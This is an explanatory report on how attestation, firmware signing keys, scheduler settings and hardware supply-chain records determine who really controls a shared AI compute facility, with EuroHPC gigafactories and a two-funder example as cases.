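# Determining who controls a shared AI compute facility: hardware attestation and supply-chain custody

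## Shared compute facilities and how machines report on themselves

An AI compute facility is a data centre with thousands of specialised, networked processors for training or running large AI models. These sites are so expensive that several parties often share the cost, and the funders, the owner of the building and the operator of the machines can all be different. Control over a facility means, roughly, the power to decide what its machines run. Evidence about who has that power comes partly from chain of custody, the checkable record of who held or changed the hardware, and partly from remote attestation, in which a device sends signed records of its software to a distant party that evaluates them.

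Recent deals divide the ownership, use and supply of a facility among several companies. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the developer SB Energy will build, own and operate a campus in Ohio, OpenAI will lease it for 20 years, and Nvidia will supply the computing hardware. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* adds that SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, that OpenAI is an investor in it, and that Nvidia is buying a stake while guaranteeing up to $105 billion of the first phase's value. The two reports disagree on whether Nvidia is the exclusive supplier for the whole campus or only for its first half. Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the asset manager Macquarie have pledged most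 of the equity for sites that will serve Anthropic. A lease or a shareholding gives its holder legal rights, but it does not show the holder whose approval a server in the building needs before it accepts new firmware, or who can move one customer's work ahead of another's.

In a hypothetical case, three governments, A, B and C, each pay a third of the cost of a facility with 10,000 AI accelerators. The facility is in country A, and a private company, the operator, runs it under contract. Government B's agreement entitles it to a third of the computing time and forbids certain uses. B's officials can visit and count the racks, but they can't see whether a server's firmware has been altered, and a rack running B's job looks much like one running A's.

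### The layers of a cluster

What B can find out depends on which part of the cluster it asks about. The layers are listed below from lowest to highest. Each one starts or feeds the layers above it, so a person who can change a low layer can usually undermine the higher ones.

| Layer | What it does | What a person who can change it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI accelerators do most of the arithmetic; ordinary processors and network chips keep them supplied | Hidden functions that software checks may never reveal |
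| Root of trust | A small circuit or piece of read-only code whose correct behaviour everyone assumes, and from which checks on all other components start | A false starting point for every later check |
| Firmware | Low-level software that starts and manages a device before and beneath the operating system | Influence over whatever loads afterwards |
| Management controller | A small computer on the server that can power, configure and update it remotely | A way into the server even when its operating system is off |
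| Operating system | Shares out memory, processors and devices among programs, often with a hypervisor that splits one server into several virtual machines | Sight of most programs and data on that server |
| Control plane | Cluster-wide software that sets up machines, accounts and permissions | Power to add or remove machines and users, and often to replace the scheduler |
| Scheduler | Decides which job runs on which machines, when, and with what priority | Power to favour, delay or shut out a party's work |
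| Jobs | The training runs and services that users submit | Little beyond that job's own results |

The accelerators, network cards, drives and management controller in one server each have their own firmware, and different companies may write and approve each piece. The scheduler poses a different difficulty, because an administrator may only need to edit a setting to put A's jobs ahead of B's, which leaves the scheduler's program file unchanged.

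### Hashes, signatures and certificates

All the machine evidence depends on a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns a 30-megabyte firmware file into 64 characters, and changing one byte of the file produces a completely different hash.

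A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The operator might lock its private key in a safe and print the public key in its contract with B. To sign a file, the holder uses the private key to compute a value, called a digital signature, from the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. If a chip maker signs a firmware file, every server that stores the maker's public key can confirm that someone with the maker's private key signed exactly that file. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what a public key belongs to. For example, the chip maker can certify that a certain key belongs to the accelerator with serial number 4711.

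These tools prove less than people tend to assume. A valid signature shows only that somebody used a private key, so if A's intelligence service has a copy of the operator's key, its signatures pass the same checks as the operator's own. A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether the software is trustworthy. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), an early critique for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this point about hashes.

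The Trusted Computing Group is the alliance of technology companies behind many specifications in this field. Its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) accepts that a software hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit or published code. If a state compels a cloud provider to install a tampered build, the customer learns nothing useful from an opaque hash of that build. The group recommends publishing the software with a transparency log, a public record that nobody can rewrite undetected, but concedes that such a log does not guarantee that anyone has read the code.

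### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

When a server starts, code in read-only memory (ROM) loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In secure boot, the running code at each step uses a stored public key to check the signature on the next piece of code, and starts it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, the running code hashes the next piece, stores that hash (the measurement) where later code cannot alter it, and then starts the next piece whatever it is. In remote attestation, the device signs its measurements and sends them as evidence to a distant party, which evaluates them.

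Suppose the operator of the example facility writes a modified hypervisor that copies B's data, and signs it with a key that the servers accept. Secure boot lets it run, as designed, because the signature is valid. Measured boot records a hash that differs from the hash of the version the three governments agreed on. B learns of the change only if it receives that measurement through remote attestation and also knows the agreed version's hash, called its reference value. Whoever holds the approval key therefore decides what secure boot allows, and identifying that holder takes separate work.

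The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, RFC 9334 (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), gives a small example of the chain. It describes a device in which the ROM measures the bootloader and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The final evidence holds two sets of claims, one about the bootloader and one about the kernel. The bootloader must be unable to change what the ROM recorded about it, since a tampered bootloader could otherwise hide the tampering. Nothing in the device measures the ROM itself, so an outside checker has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it, which is why engineers call such a component a root of trust.

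A passive record can still affect what data a machine can access. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) describes how an early security chip for PCs could "seal" data, such as an encryption key, to the measurements of one particular boot. If the machine later started a different or infected system, that system still ran, but the chip would not release the data because the measurements no longer matched.

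### One exchange, from challenge to verdict

The IETF published RFC 9334 for information only, outside its standards track, though people often call it a standard. The document also supplies the usual names for the parties. The attester is the device whose state is in question. The verifier appraises the attester's evidence. The relying party uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to send data. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device collects and signs its claims properly. A 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* justifies a separate verifier on practical grounds, because evidence can be too complicated to expect every relying party to appraise it.

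Say that government B has stored an encrypted AI model at the facility and wants to release the decryption key only to a server that started the agreed software. B is the relying party, a testing laboratory that B has hired is the verifier, the server is the attester, and the chip maker is the endorser. In the pattern that RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the exchange runs like this:

1. B asks the laboratory for a nonce, a random number that the server could not have predicted, and passes it to the server.
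2. The server gathers its measurements, adds the nonce, signs the whole with a private key that its hardware protects, and returns this evidence to B.
3. B does not try to interpret the evidence and forwards it to the laboratory.
4. The laboratory uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine device. It checks that the nonce is the one it issued, then compares the measurements with its reference values under a written policy.
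5. The laboratory signs its verdict and sends it to B, which applies a policy of its own and releases the key or withholds it.

B needs its own policy in the last step because a pass may mean only that some genuine machine is running the right software. The IETF text gives the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. B likewise wants a server in the facility it paid for, so it needs to recognise the individual device.

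The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old, favourable answer. What it dates, however, is the signature. The measurements underneath may be much older. For evidence that also states the age of its claims, RFC 9334 gives a fuller test:

(time of appraisal − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

If a server last started 40 days ago, its boot measurements are 40 days old even when its reply arrives two seconds after the nonce. The laboratory also depends on the device to report that age correctly. Rejecting boot measurements more than a minute old would force constant restarts, so a verifier will normally accept old ones. A change made to the running system since the last start can then go unnoticed unless something measures it as it happens.

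RFC 9334 lets one organisation fill several roles, which is a serious weakness for a shared facility. If the operator runs the verifier, it picks the policy and the reference values, so B receives only the operator's assessment of itself. The Trusted Computing Group moves partly in this direction by combining the verifier and the relying party, on the reasonable ground that a verifier does nothing for security if nobody reads its results. It describes a cloud operator that checks its own fleet and shows customers a few signals, such as the vendor, serial number and software version. That may satisfy an ordinary cloud customer, but B would depend on what the operator chose to show for everything except the chip maker's certificate, which B could check for itself.

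In another common arrangement, the passport model, the server collects one verdict and presents it to each relying party in turn. This would spare A, B and C three separate checks, provided all three trust the same verifier.

The key that B releases must be protected from the machine's administrator. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area meant to provide this protection for code and data. The processor keeps the operating system out of the area and typically encrypts its memory. The form now common in data centres is the confidential virtual machine, in which the protected area holds a whole virtual machine. B can use attestation to check what started there before sending anything secret. AI work complicates this because the data must also travel to the accelerators. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support an encrypted link that ends inside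 the confidential virtual machine, so the host operating system can no longer read the traffic. The group also warns that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside through subtle leakage. Even when the arrangement works, it only stops the operator from reading or tampering with B's code and data, and the operator can still delay B's job or switch the server off.

### The old dispute over trusted computing

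Most of these ideas come from trusted computing, a programme that provoked a bitter argument two decades ago. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, traces the secure start-up of modern machines to a 1997 paper by Bill Arbaugh, Dave Farber and Jonathan Smith. Arbaugh's idea came from work at the US National Security Agency on restarting network switches remotely. An alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM then brought it to ordinary PCs, first as the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) and later as the Trusted Computing Group.

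Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that the design would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. A film company's server could require attestation and send films only to machines running an approved player. Whoever controlled the approval system would hold enormous power, including the power to censor.

Safford, an IBM researcher writing in his own name, had already answered an earlier edition of Anderson's text and had checked his claims on real hardware. He wrote that the chip executed nothing and could not block software, and that the TCPA specification did not include the lists of approved components and revoked serial numbers that critics described. Owners could switch the chip off, and its designers had not tried to make it resist physical attack by its owner, because its purpose was to protect the owner's keys from viruses. Safford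 seems to have been right about what the chip did, since Anderson's 2003 edition describes the chip then in use as a passive component that stores a hash and assigns the more active role to an initial version.

But even a passive chip worried Schoen. If a machine can only report its software truthfully, a bank can refuse every customer who uses a browser it dislikes, and the design treats the owner as another adversary. Defenders replied that nobody has to give an attestation. Schoen thought this unrealistic, because services that people depend on would demand one. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner who is physically present make the machine attest to software it was not running. Attestation would still expose a virus, because a virus could not invoke the override. Schoen acknowledged that, with the override, nobody could trust a remote computer while distrusting its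 owner. He reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a piece for Linux Journal, that the companies had so far resisted the idea.

Events since then have supported Schoen's argument more than the reassurances. *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, a 2002 essay by the free-software campaigner Stallman, warned that such machines would obey media companies. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman judged the chips harmless because they had failed as a platform for remote attestation of copy protection. He withdrew that judgement in a 2022 postscript. By then newer chips supported remote attestation, and a Google service was using it to check for official versions of Android. As a result, some banking apps refused to run on a modified version, which is very close to Schoen's example of the bank and the browser.

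Like the bank, Government B wants reliable facts from a machine that someone else holds. If the operator had an Owner Override, the facility's attestations would be worthless to B. B therefore needs the property that the critics opposed, and it takes on the danger they described, because the chip maker and whoever writes the approval policy gain power over all three governments. Schoen's remedy also assumed that a computer has one known owner. Here three governments have paid for the machines and a company runs them, so "let the owner decide" cannot be applied until someone establishes which of them can actually exercise an owner's powers.

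## What it means to control a facility

Knowing who paid for a data centre, who owns the machines or the building, or who runs the machines day to day isn't enough to determine who controls it. Suppose a development bank finances a cluster, a leasing company owns the servers, a landlord keeps them in a locked hall, and a contractor operates them remotely. The servers accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. If the contractor finds a security hole in the firmware, it can write a fix, but the servers will reject it until the manufacturer signs it. The bank can call in its loan, the leasing company can sue, and the landlord can cut the power, but none of these powers lets its holder choose the firmware.

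Control also includes the ability to stop somebody else from changing what the machines run, so several parties can each have some of it.

The three-government facility has too many parties to follow through every check, so the rest of this report uses a simpler example. Funder A paid 60% of the cost and Funder B paid 40%. Their money bought 8,000 accelerators, in 1,000 servers of 8 each, from a manufacturer, the Vendor. A private company, the Operator, runs the servers. If computing time is divided in proportion to funding, B should get the equivalent of 3,200 accelerators around the clock. In their contract, the funders also promise each other joint control of the facility.

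### Joint control in accounting

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements* governs how companies account for businesses they share. Under this standard, parties have joint control only if all of them must agree to any decision about the "relevant activities", which are those that significantly affect the arrangement's returns.

In one of the standard's worked examples, three parties have 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes, and a decision needs 75%. The largest party can block any decision, because the other two reach only 50% together, but it can't decide anything alone. With the 30% party it reaches 80%, so those two have joint control. The 20% party can neither decide nor block. In another example, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The largest party can reach 75% with either of the others, so neither small party's consent is essential. The arrangement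 does not count as joint unless the contract specifies which parties have to agree.

If the funders of the example facility vote in proportion to their money and a simple majority is enough, A decides everything and B's 40% gives it no say. If a decision needs more than 60% of the votes, neither can act without the other, which meets the accounting test for joint control even if the contract does not use the term. B would still fail the test if it had only protective rights, perhaps a veto over selling the whole facility.

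An assessor can borrow a good deal from the standard. It separates deciding from blocking, looks at particular decisions, and requires a fresh assessment when the facts change, which suits a facility where keys and staff change. But an accountant looks mainly at what the parties have agreed. A clause requiring both funders' consent to a firmware change doesn't prevent an engineer at the Operator from making the change with an administrator's password. An accountant might well also treat the firmware update as routine maintenance, and count the budget and the choice of customers as the relevant activities.

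The accounting test can also miss a party. Under the test, a party controls an arrangement only if it has power over it and exposure, or rights, to its variable returns. A Vendor that sold its servers for a fixed price has no stake in the facility's returns, so the test would not count it as having control even if only the Vendor could approve firmware.

Under the standard, an arrangement can still count as jointly controlled if an arbitration clause lets disputed decisions go ahead without unanimous consent. That's reasonable for most businesses, because a tribunal can award damages later. But damages help B much less if someone has already used altered firmware to copy its AI model. A funder can therefore have joint control in its accounts without having any technical control.

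### Six powers to check

The table below divides control of a facility into six powers, because the question of who controls it is too broad to check in a server hall. Each party in the example has a column, and the assessor fills in the empty cells.

| Power | What the assessor has to find out | Funder A | Funder B | Operator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve firmware | Whose signature a firmware file needs before a device accepts it | | | | |
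| Install firmware | Who can load an approved file onto a device | | | | |
| Replace the approval keys | Who can change which signatures a device accepts | | | | |
| Set reference values | Who writes the list of measurements that the verifier treats as correct | | | | |
| Decide which jobs run | Who can start, delay, rank or stop work on the cluster | | | | |
| Admit people and parts | Who can create administrator accounts, let people into the hall, or add hardware | | | | |

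Each cell records whether a party can act alone, act only with others, only block others from acting, or do none of these. The entry is based on what the party is able to do, regardless of what the contract allows.

Approving firmware and installing it are separate because different parties often do them. Suppose the Vendor signs firmware and the Operator installs it. The Vendor's new version has no effect until the Operator installs it, and the Operator can install only versions that the Vendor has signed. Neither funder has any part in this. On some devices, the Operator could still go back to an old version with a known flaw, because the Vendor's signature on that version remains valid.

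If the Operator can replace a server's approval keys with its own, it no longer needs the Vendor's signature and can approve whatever it likes. IBM uses the term "firmware owner" for the party whose keys determine which firmware a device accepts, regardless of who bought the device.

A party that sets reference values affects what everyone else learns about the machines, though it changes nothing on them. An Operator with this power can add the measurement of altered firmware to the reference values, and B will then receive a favourable verdict on firmware it never agreed to.

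Controlling jobs doesn't require changing firmware, since editing a priority setting can be enough to push B's work to the back of the queue. Controlling which people and parts are admitted works more slowly, but it can give someone all the other powers. A new administrator may be able to do everything the old one could, and a replacement network card arrives with its own firmware and keys.

"Only with others" and "only to block" are easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens if a party does nothing. If a firmware file needs signatures from both funders, the change cannot go ahead until B signs, and B's entry is "with Funder A". If A may go ahead unless B objects within ten days, the change goes through when B does nothing, so B can only block. This veto is of little use unless B reliably hears of the proposal before the ten days are up.

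The assessor should also name the partners in every "with others" entry. If any two of A, B and the Operator can approve a change, each has a "with others" entry, but A and the Operator can overrule B whenever they agree. B then has neither a veto nor joint control in the accounting sense.

Several cells in a row can read "alone", because two administrators can each have full rights. A single such entry means that power is not under joint control. For example, even if the two funders always follow their procedure for approving jobs together, it doesn't bind an Operator who can start jobs without them. The firmware rows may need to be repeated for each type of device, because the approver can differ between types.

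### How EuroHPC divides the powers

The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its 2021 founding regulation (full text on EUR-Lex) separates payment, ownership and operation fairly clearly. Each machine is in a member state, where a "hosting entity" that represents one state or a consortium of states runs it. The Joint Undertaking selects that entity and signs a hosting agreement with it before buying the machine.

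An amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), added AI gigafactories, much larger sites that a mostly private consortium sets up and runs. The main terms compare as follows.

| | High-end supercomputer | Mid-range supercomputer | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's payment | Up to 50% of purchase and running costs | Up to 35% of purchase and running costs | Up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment |
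| Who pays the rest | Participating states | Participating states | States at least match the EU; the consortium pays the remainder and all running costs |
| Legal title | Joint Undertaking | Joint Undertaking and national authorities | Joint Undertaking owns the EU's share, or the EU buys computing time instead |
| Daily operation | Hosting entity | Hosting entity | Hosting entity that the consortium chooses |
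| EU's computing time | In proportion to its payment, at most 50% | In proportion to its payment, at most 35% | In proportion to its payment |

The 2021 rules for the supercomputers give the paying members a say over some of the six powers. The Joint Undertaking's Governing Board, on which the EU and the states sit, can limit which suppliers may bid if security justifies it. This gives the board power over parts at the time of purchase. Only members that contribute resources to a machine can vote on its purchase and operation. Researchers and companies that use the machines sit on an advisory board with technology suppliers.

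The Governing Board also sets the conditions for the EU's share of computing time, and the states in a hosting consortium divide the remaining time among themselves. If the EU asks, the Joint Undertaking's executive director must grant direct access for crisis management or for purposes the EU considers essential to its security and defence. This is a strong power over jobs on paper, but the hosting entity runs the machine, so its staff would presumably have to make room for this work. The director's instruction takes effect only if they carry it out or if someone else has the necessary administrator rights.

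The 2021 regulation requires a hosting agreement to cover a list of subjects that includes acceptance tests, liability, quality of service, energy use, the accounting of computing time and the eventual transfer of ownership. Firmware and scheduling software are not on the list. The hosting entity has to keep the machine secure, which probably includes updating its firmware, but the list doesn't require the agreement to name who approves an update. The agreement must also provide for a certified audit of running costs and users' computing time, along with a yearly report. Such an audit could show that the EU received its computing time last year without showing who could have withheld it.

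This silence is weak evidence about actual practice, because a regulation is an unlikely place for firmware terms and the individual agreements may contain them. EuroHPC JU's (2022) draft model agreement for mid-range machines has separate provisions for the hosting entity's obligations, the Joint Undertaking's obligations, and delivery and installation. A EuroHPC JU document records that the Governing Board formally approved a model agreement for the Joint Undertaking's newer AI supercomputers. An assessor would need the signed agreement for the particular machine, including any technical annexes.

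Even a prospective partner can struggle to find out in advance what powers it would have. In a Q&A that EuroHPC JU (2024) published for a planned industrial supercomputer, a company asked how many votes it would have in the final decision on the system. The reply referred the company to an agreement that the hosting entity had yet to make with the private partners.

### AI gigafactories

The gigafactories come closer to the example facility, because private companies lead them and one gigafactory may have sites in several countries. If the EU pays its full 17% and the states only match it, the public side has 34% of the computing time, a little less than Funder B.

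The 2026 regulation gives the public funders a governance body, and the consortium needs that body's explicit approval to sign access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise security concerns, make major changes in ownership or financial structure, move critical assets out of the EU, or significantly change the site's strategic purpose. On other matters the consortium keeps its "management and operational autonomy". In the table's terms, the public funders share in a few large decisions, but the regulation gives them no role in approving firmware, replacing keys or setting reference values.

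What the list covers could matter a great deal. Suppose an American chip maker wants a remote maintenance account on every server. That account might be far more powerful than an ordinary user's, but it is unclear whether a maintenance contract would count as an "access agreement" that needs the public body's approval.

This regulation requires Union-funded research projects to have reserved computing resources with "guaranteed availability and scheduling priority". Somebody still has to configure the scheduler to provide this, and the text doesn't specify who may change the configuration afterwards or how the EU would notice a change. These questions are harder to answer for a gigafactory with sites in two countries, because the regulation requires the sites to work as one integrated technical entity under a single consortium. If the sites share one scheduler, an administrator in one country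 may be able to reorder work in the other.

The regulation also requires the consortium's coordinator, the company that signs the hosting agreement, to be controlled by people or companies established in the EU, through ownership "or via other means". The definition of control comes from EU law on money laundering and competition, so it concerns influence over a company. A coordinator could pass that test and still run servers whose firmware only a foreign manufacturer can approve. A gigafactory's suppliers must meet their own eligibility conditions. The drafters evidently saw the danger of a Vendor that is also a part owner, but they chose a contractual remedy, which is that the hosting agreement must include stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest if a supplier joins the consortium.

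The hosting agreements leave room to fill these gaps. Each has to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU, which could reasonably cover firmware keys. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported on 30 July 2026 that the call for the first sites was open. According to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*, 18 member states have joined the procurement, bids close on 12 November, and selection should follow in early 2027. The funders still have time to ask for a written answer to each row of the table.

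EuroHPC and the member states may have less leverage than part owners would. Bug.hr's *Europska unija pokrenula natječaj za AI gigatvornice vrijedan više od 30 milijardi* reports that they will jointly buy computing time in this call, which would make them large customers with no title to the servers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical commentary, similarly describes the public money as guaranteed demand. Owning the servers would not by itself have given them the firmware keys, but an owner can at least make the keys a condition of purchase. Qazinform reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so many entries in the Vendor column will probably concern American companies.

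### Proposals for shared development and shared approval

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposing that "bridge powers" build advanced AI together. These are mid-sized economies that have talent and money but can't individually match the United States or China. The researchers project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The partnership would pool its members' computing capacity and minimise its use of machines located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. The researchers consider renting acceptable at the start but think it creates substantial vulnerabilities over time.

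A foreign landlord or cloud company can cut off service, so the worry behind this advice is sound. But location and ownership establish only possession and title. A partnership could own every server, keep them all on its members' soil, and still depend on a foreign manufacturer to sign each firmware update. Its members, who may not fully trust one another, would also have to agree on how to allocate the six powers among themselves.

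In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies to shared computing the work of Elinor Ostrom, the economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. He counts EuroHPC among the initiatives that pool publicly funded capacity for broad access, and he treats technical architecture as a means of governance equal to written rules. That supports checking keys and settings as carefully as contracts. One of Ostrom's principles is that the people who monitor a shared resource should answer to its users or be users themselves. In the example facility, this would require the funders, or a laboratory answerable to both of them, to set the reference values rather than let the Operator set its own.

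Proposals for multiparty approval of training runs are meant to build the accountants' unanimity rule into the cluster. In a simple version, Funder A and Funder B each keep a private key, and the scheduler starts a job above an agreed size only if the request carries both signatures. The signatures should cover a hash of the job's code and settings, so that nobody can get approval for one job and then run another. If any two of three key holders can approve a job, the facility keeps working when one is unreachable, but two can overrule the third.

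Such a scheme would give B a real veto only if nobody could remove the check. An Operator that can edit the scheduler can delete the requirement for B's signature. Moving the check into the accelerators' firmware would stop an ordinary administrator from removing it, but anyone who can approve and install new firmware still could. The size limit is another weakness, because a user might split one large training run into several jobs that each fall below it. Lowering the limit makes that harder but also puts more of A's everyday work under B's veto, which a funder that paid 60% of the cost may refuse to accept.

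## Tracing hardware and firmware from factory to rack

A rule that every large job needs both funders' signatures only works if the machine enforcing it is the one everybody thinks it is. Someone who replaced a server's management controller while the server was being shipped from the factory might be able to turn off the signature check without holding any of the keys named in the contract. So before asking who holds which key, the assessor has to establish whether the 1,000 servers in the hall are the ones the Vendor built, and whether their firmware was compiled from the source code its developers reviewed.

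### The records for one server

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre equipment, lists eight stages at which such products need protection, from design to operation. Repair and disposal belong on the list too, because new parts arrive during repairs and old keys leave with scrapped machines. For server 417, one of the thousand, the assessor should ask for the following records.

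| Stage | Record to demand | Substitution it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | The chip maker's certificate for the key inside each chip, with serial and batch numbers | A counterfeit chip, or one from a batch that the maker never sold to the Vendor |
| Server assembly | A signed parts list that refers to a key inside the server | A part that someone swapped after the Vendor signed the list |
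| Shipping | A signed handover at each transfer, with times and seal numbers | A missing or exchanged server, or hours for which nobody can account |
| Acceptance | The results of a comparison between the server and its parts list, run by the funders' own laboratory | A server or part that differs from what left the factory |
| Repair | A signed change record with the serial numbers of the old and new parts | A swap that nobody reported, or a "repair" to a part that had not failed |
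| Disposal | A destruction record by serial number, and proof that the verifier no longer accepts the server's keys | A scrapped server, or its security chip, still at work somewhere else |

Shipping records are the weakest of these. A carrier's signature shows where and when a crate changed hands, and an intact seal suggests that nobody opened it on the way, but neither is evidence of what was originally packed inside. A signed parts list helps provide that evidence. If the Vendor signs the list before 417 leaves the factory, and the laboratory compares the list with the machine after delivery, the comparison should reveal many swaps made in between, even if a freight company kept no records.

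Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) built a demonstration of this idea at NIST, the US standards institute, and describe it in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34). The guide assumes that a computer has arrived through channels nobody can verify, such as an ordinary shop. It illustrates the danger with an invented company that buys servers from a reseller it has used before and lets the reseller's technicians help install them. The new servers are 25% slower than the old ones and send traffic to foreign addresses. The reseller checks its own supplies only after these problems are discovered, and finds counterfeit parts in its warehouse.

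### Platform certificates

The signed parts list has a standard form called a platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) links a machine's serial number to its trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and boot measurements. The current version, updated in January 2026, also allows roots of trust other than a TPM.

Each TPM contains a private "endorsement key", and the TPM's maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. The platform certificate refers to that certificate, so two companies vouch for different parts of one machine. In the NIST demonstration, for example, the chip company Infineon had certified the TPM in an HP laptop, and HP's test authority had signed the laptop's platform certificate.

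For server 417, the Vendor would record the serial number of the TPM's certificate. It would then list the eight accelerators, the network cards and the management controller by manufacturer, model and serial number, and sign the result. Copying 417's platform certificate onto an altered server achieves little, because that server's TPM can't prove that it holds 417's endorsement key. Since 2020, list entries can also point to a part's own certificate, so the server's certificate can lead to one for an accelerator board, and from there to certificates for the board's components.

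The standard lets the issuer of a platform certificate decide whether to include a parts list and how much to put in it. Comparing a machine against the list will not detect a change to a part that isn't on it, so the funders should name the parts that the list must include in the purchase contract.

The standard also lets anyone issue a platform certificate. The manufacturer normally issues the first one, but the verifier's own policy determines whose certificates it accepts. Certificates are not difficult to make, and in the first phase of the demonstration NIST's laboratory produced them itself for Dell and HP laptops with freely available software. An Operator that ran the verifier could therefore approve its own parts lists.

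### What NIST compared on delivery

The NIST team worked first with laptops and then with servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. Each manufacturer had its own tools. The Dell server's check is a good model for what a laboratory might do with 417:

1. The tool reads the certificate from the server's management controller. It checks Dell's signature and follows the chain of certificates back to Dell's root certificate.
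2. It sends the controller a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer. A certificate copied from another server fails here.
3. If either check fails, the tool stops before it trusts any information about the parts.
4. Otherwise it takes an inventory of the machine and compares it with the factory's list. The comparison includes the identity of the management controller and the serial number of the TPM's certificate.
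5. It reports any swapped or missing part as a mismatch, and logs what the factory installed beside what it found.

All this works without a network connection, so new machines can be tested in quarantine before they join the main network, as the guide advises. Intel's tool made a similar comparison of the motherboard, chassis, processor, memory modules, power supplies and drives.

Diamond and colleagues tested Intel's tool by giving it the component record of a different machine, and then the wrong platform certificate. The tool rejected both. They also changed a virtual machine's virtual hardware after it had passed its first check, and the monitoring software detected the change.

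These tests show that the tools detect when a machine does not match its record. The guide describes no test of a counterfeit built to imitate a genuine part, which would be harder to detect. Much of the inventory is data that the parts report about themselves, so a fake network card that reports the genuine card's model and serial number could pass. The guide states that its analysis was not a comprehensive security test and that nobody acted as an attacker.

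A part with its own private key is harder to imitate, because a fake would need a genuine part's key to pass the check. In the NIST demonstration, three Seagate hard drives each signed a fresh challenge, and the tool checked the signatures against Seagate's certificates. The drives then returned signed hashes of their firmware. The Open Compute Project's design extends this approach to every server device that can support it, and the server either accepts each device or decides on a remedy. The funders could make such keys a purchase condition for accelerators and network cards, which the NIST demonstration did not cover.

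A successful comparison shows only that 417 arrived as the Vendor described it. If the Vendor fitted an altered controller before signing the list, everything would still match. The comparison also covers firmware much less fully than parts. NIST's team scanned for unexpected or outdated firmware versions but left signed firmware measurements from the manufacturers as future work, because these depended on the manufacturers' support.

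### Repair and disposal

Suppose a network card in 417 fails after eight months and a technician replaces it. The server no longer matches its original certificate, so every later comparison will fail until someone updates the record. Diamond and colleagues tried or described three ways of doing this, which give the power to approve a new part to different people:

- **The owner signs the change.** A "delta" certificate lists only what changed and refers back to the original certificate. After several repairs, these form a chain. The organisation that owns the machine generally issues them.
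- **The platform's supplier issues a new record.** An administrator uploads the new configuration to Intel's portal, and Intel's system generates new certificates.
- **The manufacturer's technicians update the list.** Dell's staff use special tools to create a new parts list, and the authority that signed the original list signs the new one.

In the example facility, the Operator's staff do the repairs, so they would probably also sign the delta certificates. An employee could then install an altered card and sign a certificate that makes it appear legitimate. Funder B can reduce this risk by having its laboratory accept a delta certificate only if the Vendor or both funders have also signed it. If 3% of the accelerators failed each year, this rule would require 240 extra approvals a year, which is tolerable if the laboratory can check them in batches.

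Spare parts need the same records as the servers. Otherwise an attacker who can't reach server 417 on its way from the factory can put an altered card on the spares shelf and wait for a card to fail. The laboratory should also check the serial number of the failed card against the one in the certificate. If they differ, the technician has either returned the wrong card by mistake or kept the original.

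If a scrapped server's TPM still works, it still holds its endorsement key, and its certificates still look valid. If the verifier continues to accept that key, someone could use the chip to answer attestation challenges for a server that is no longer in the hall. The assessor should therefore compare the destruction records with the verifier's list of accepted keys and look for any server that appears in both.

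### From source code to firmware image

Firmware has its own supply chain. Suppose the Vendor releases version 2.8 of the firmware for 417's management controller. The Vendor's developers wrote source code, and a program called a compiler translated it into the binary file that the controller runs. The Vendor's signature doesn't show that this file was built from the source code that people examined, so the assessor needs other records to establish that link.

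In code review, the first step, a second developer reads each change before it becomes part of the product, and the project's history records who wrote it and who approved it. The assessor can look for changes that nobody reviewed or that only their author approved. This history covers only the source code, so it would not show anything that an attacker with access to the build machine added afterwards.

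Build provenance is a statement of which source code went into a build, which system ran the build, and the hash of the result. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades this evidence. At its first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so a developer who controls those instructions can't forge the statement.

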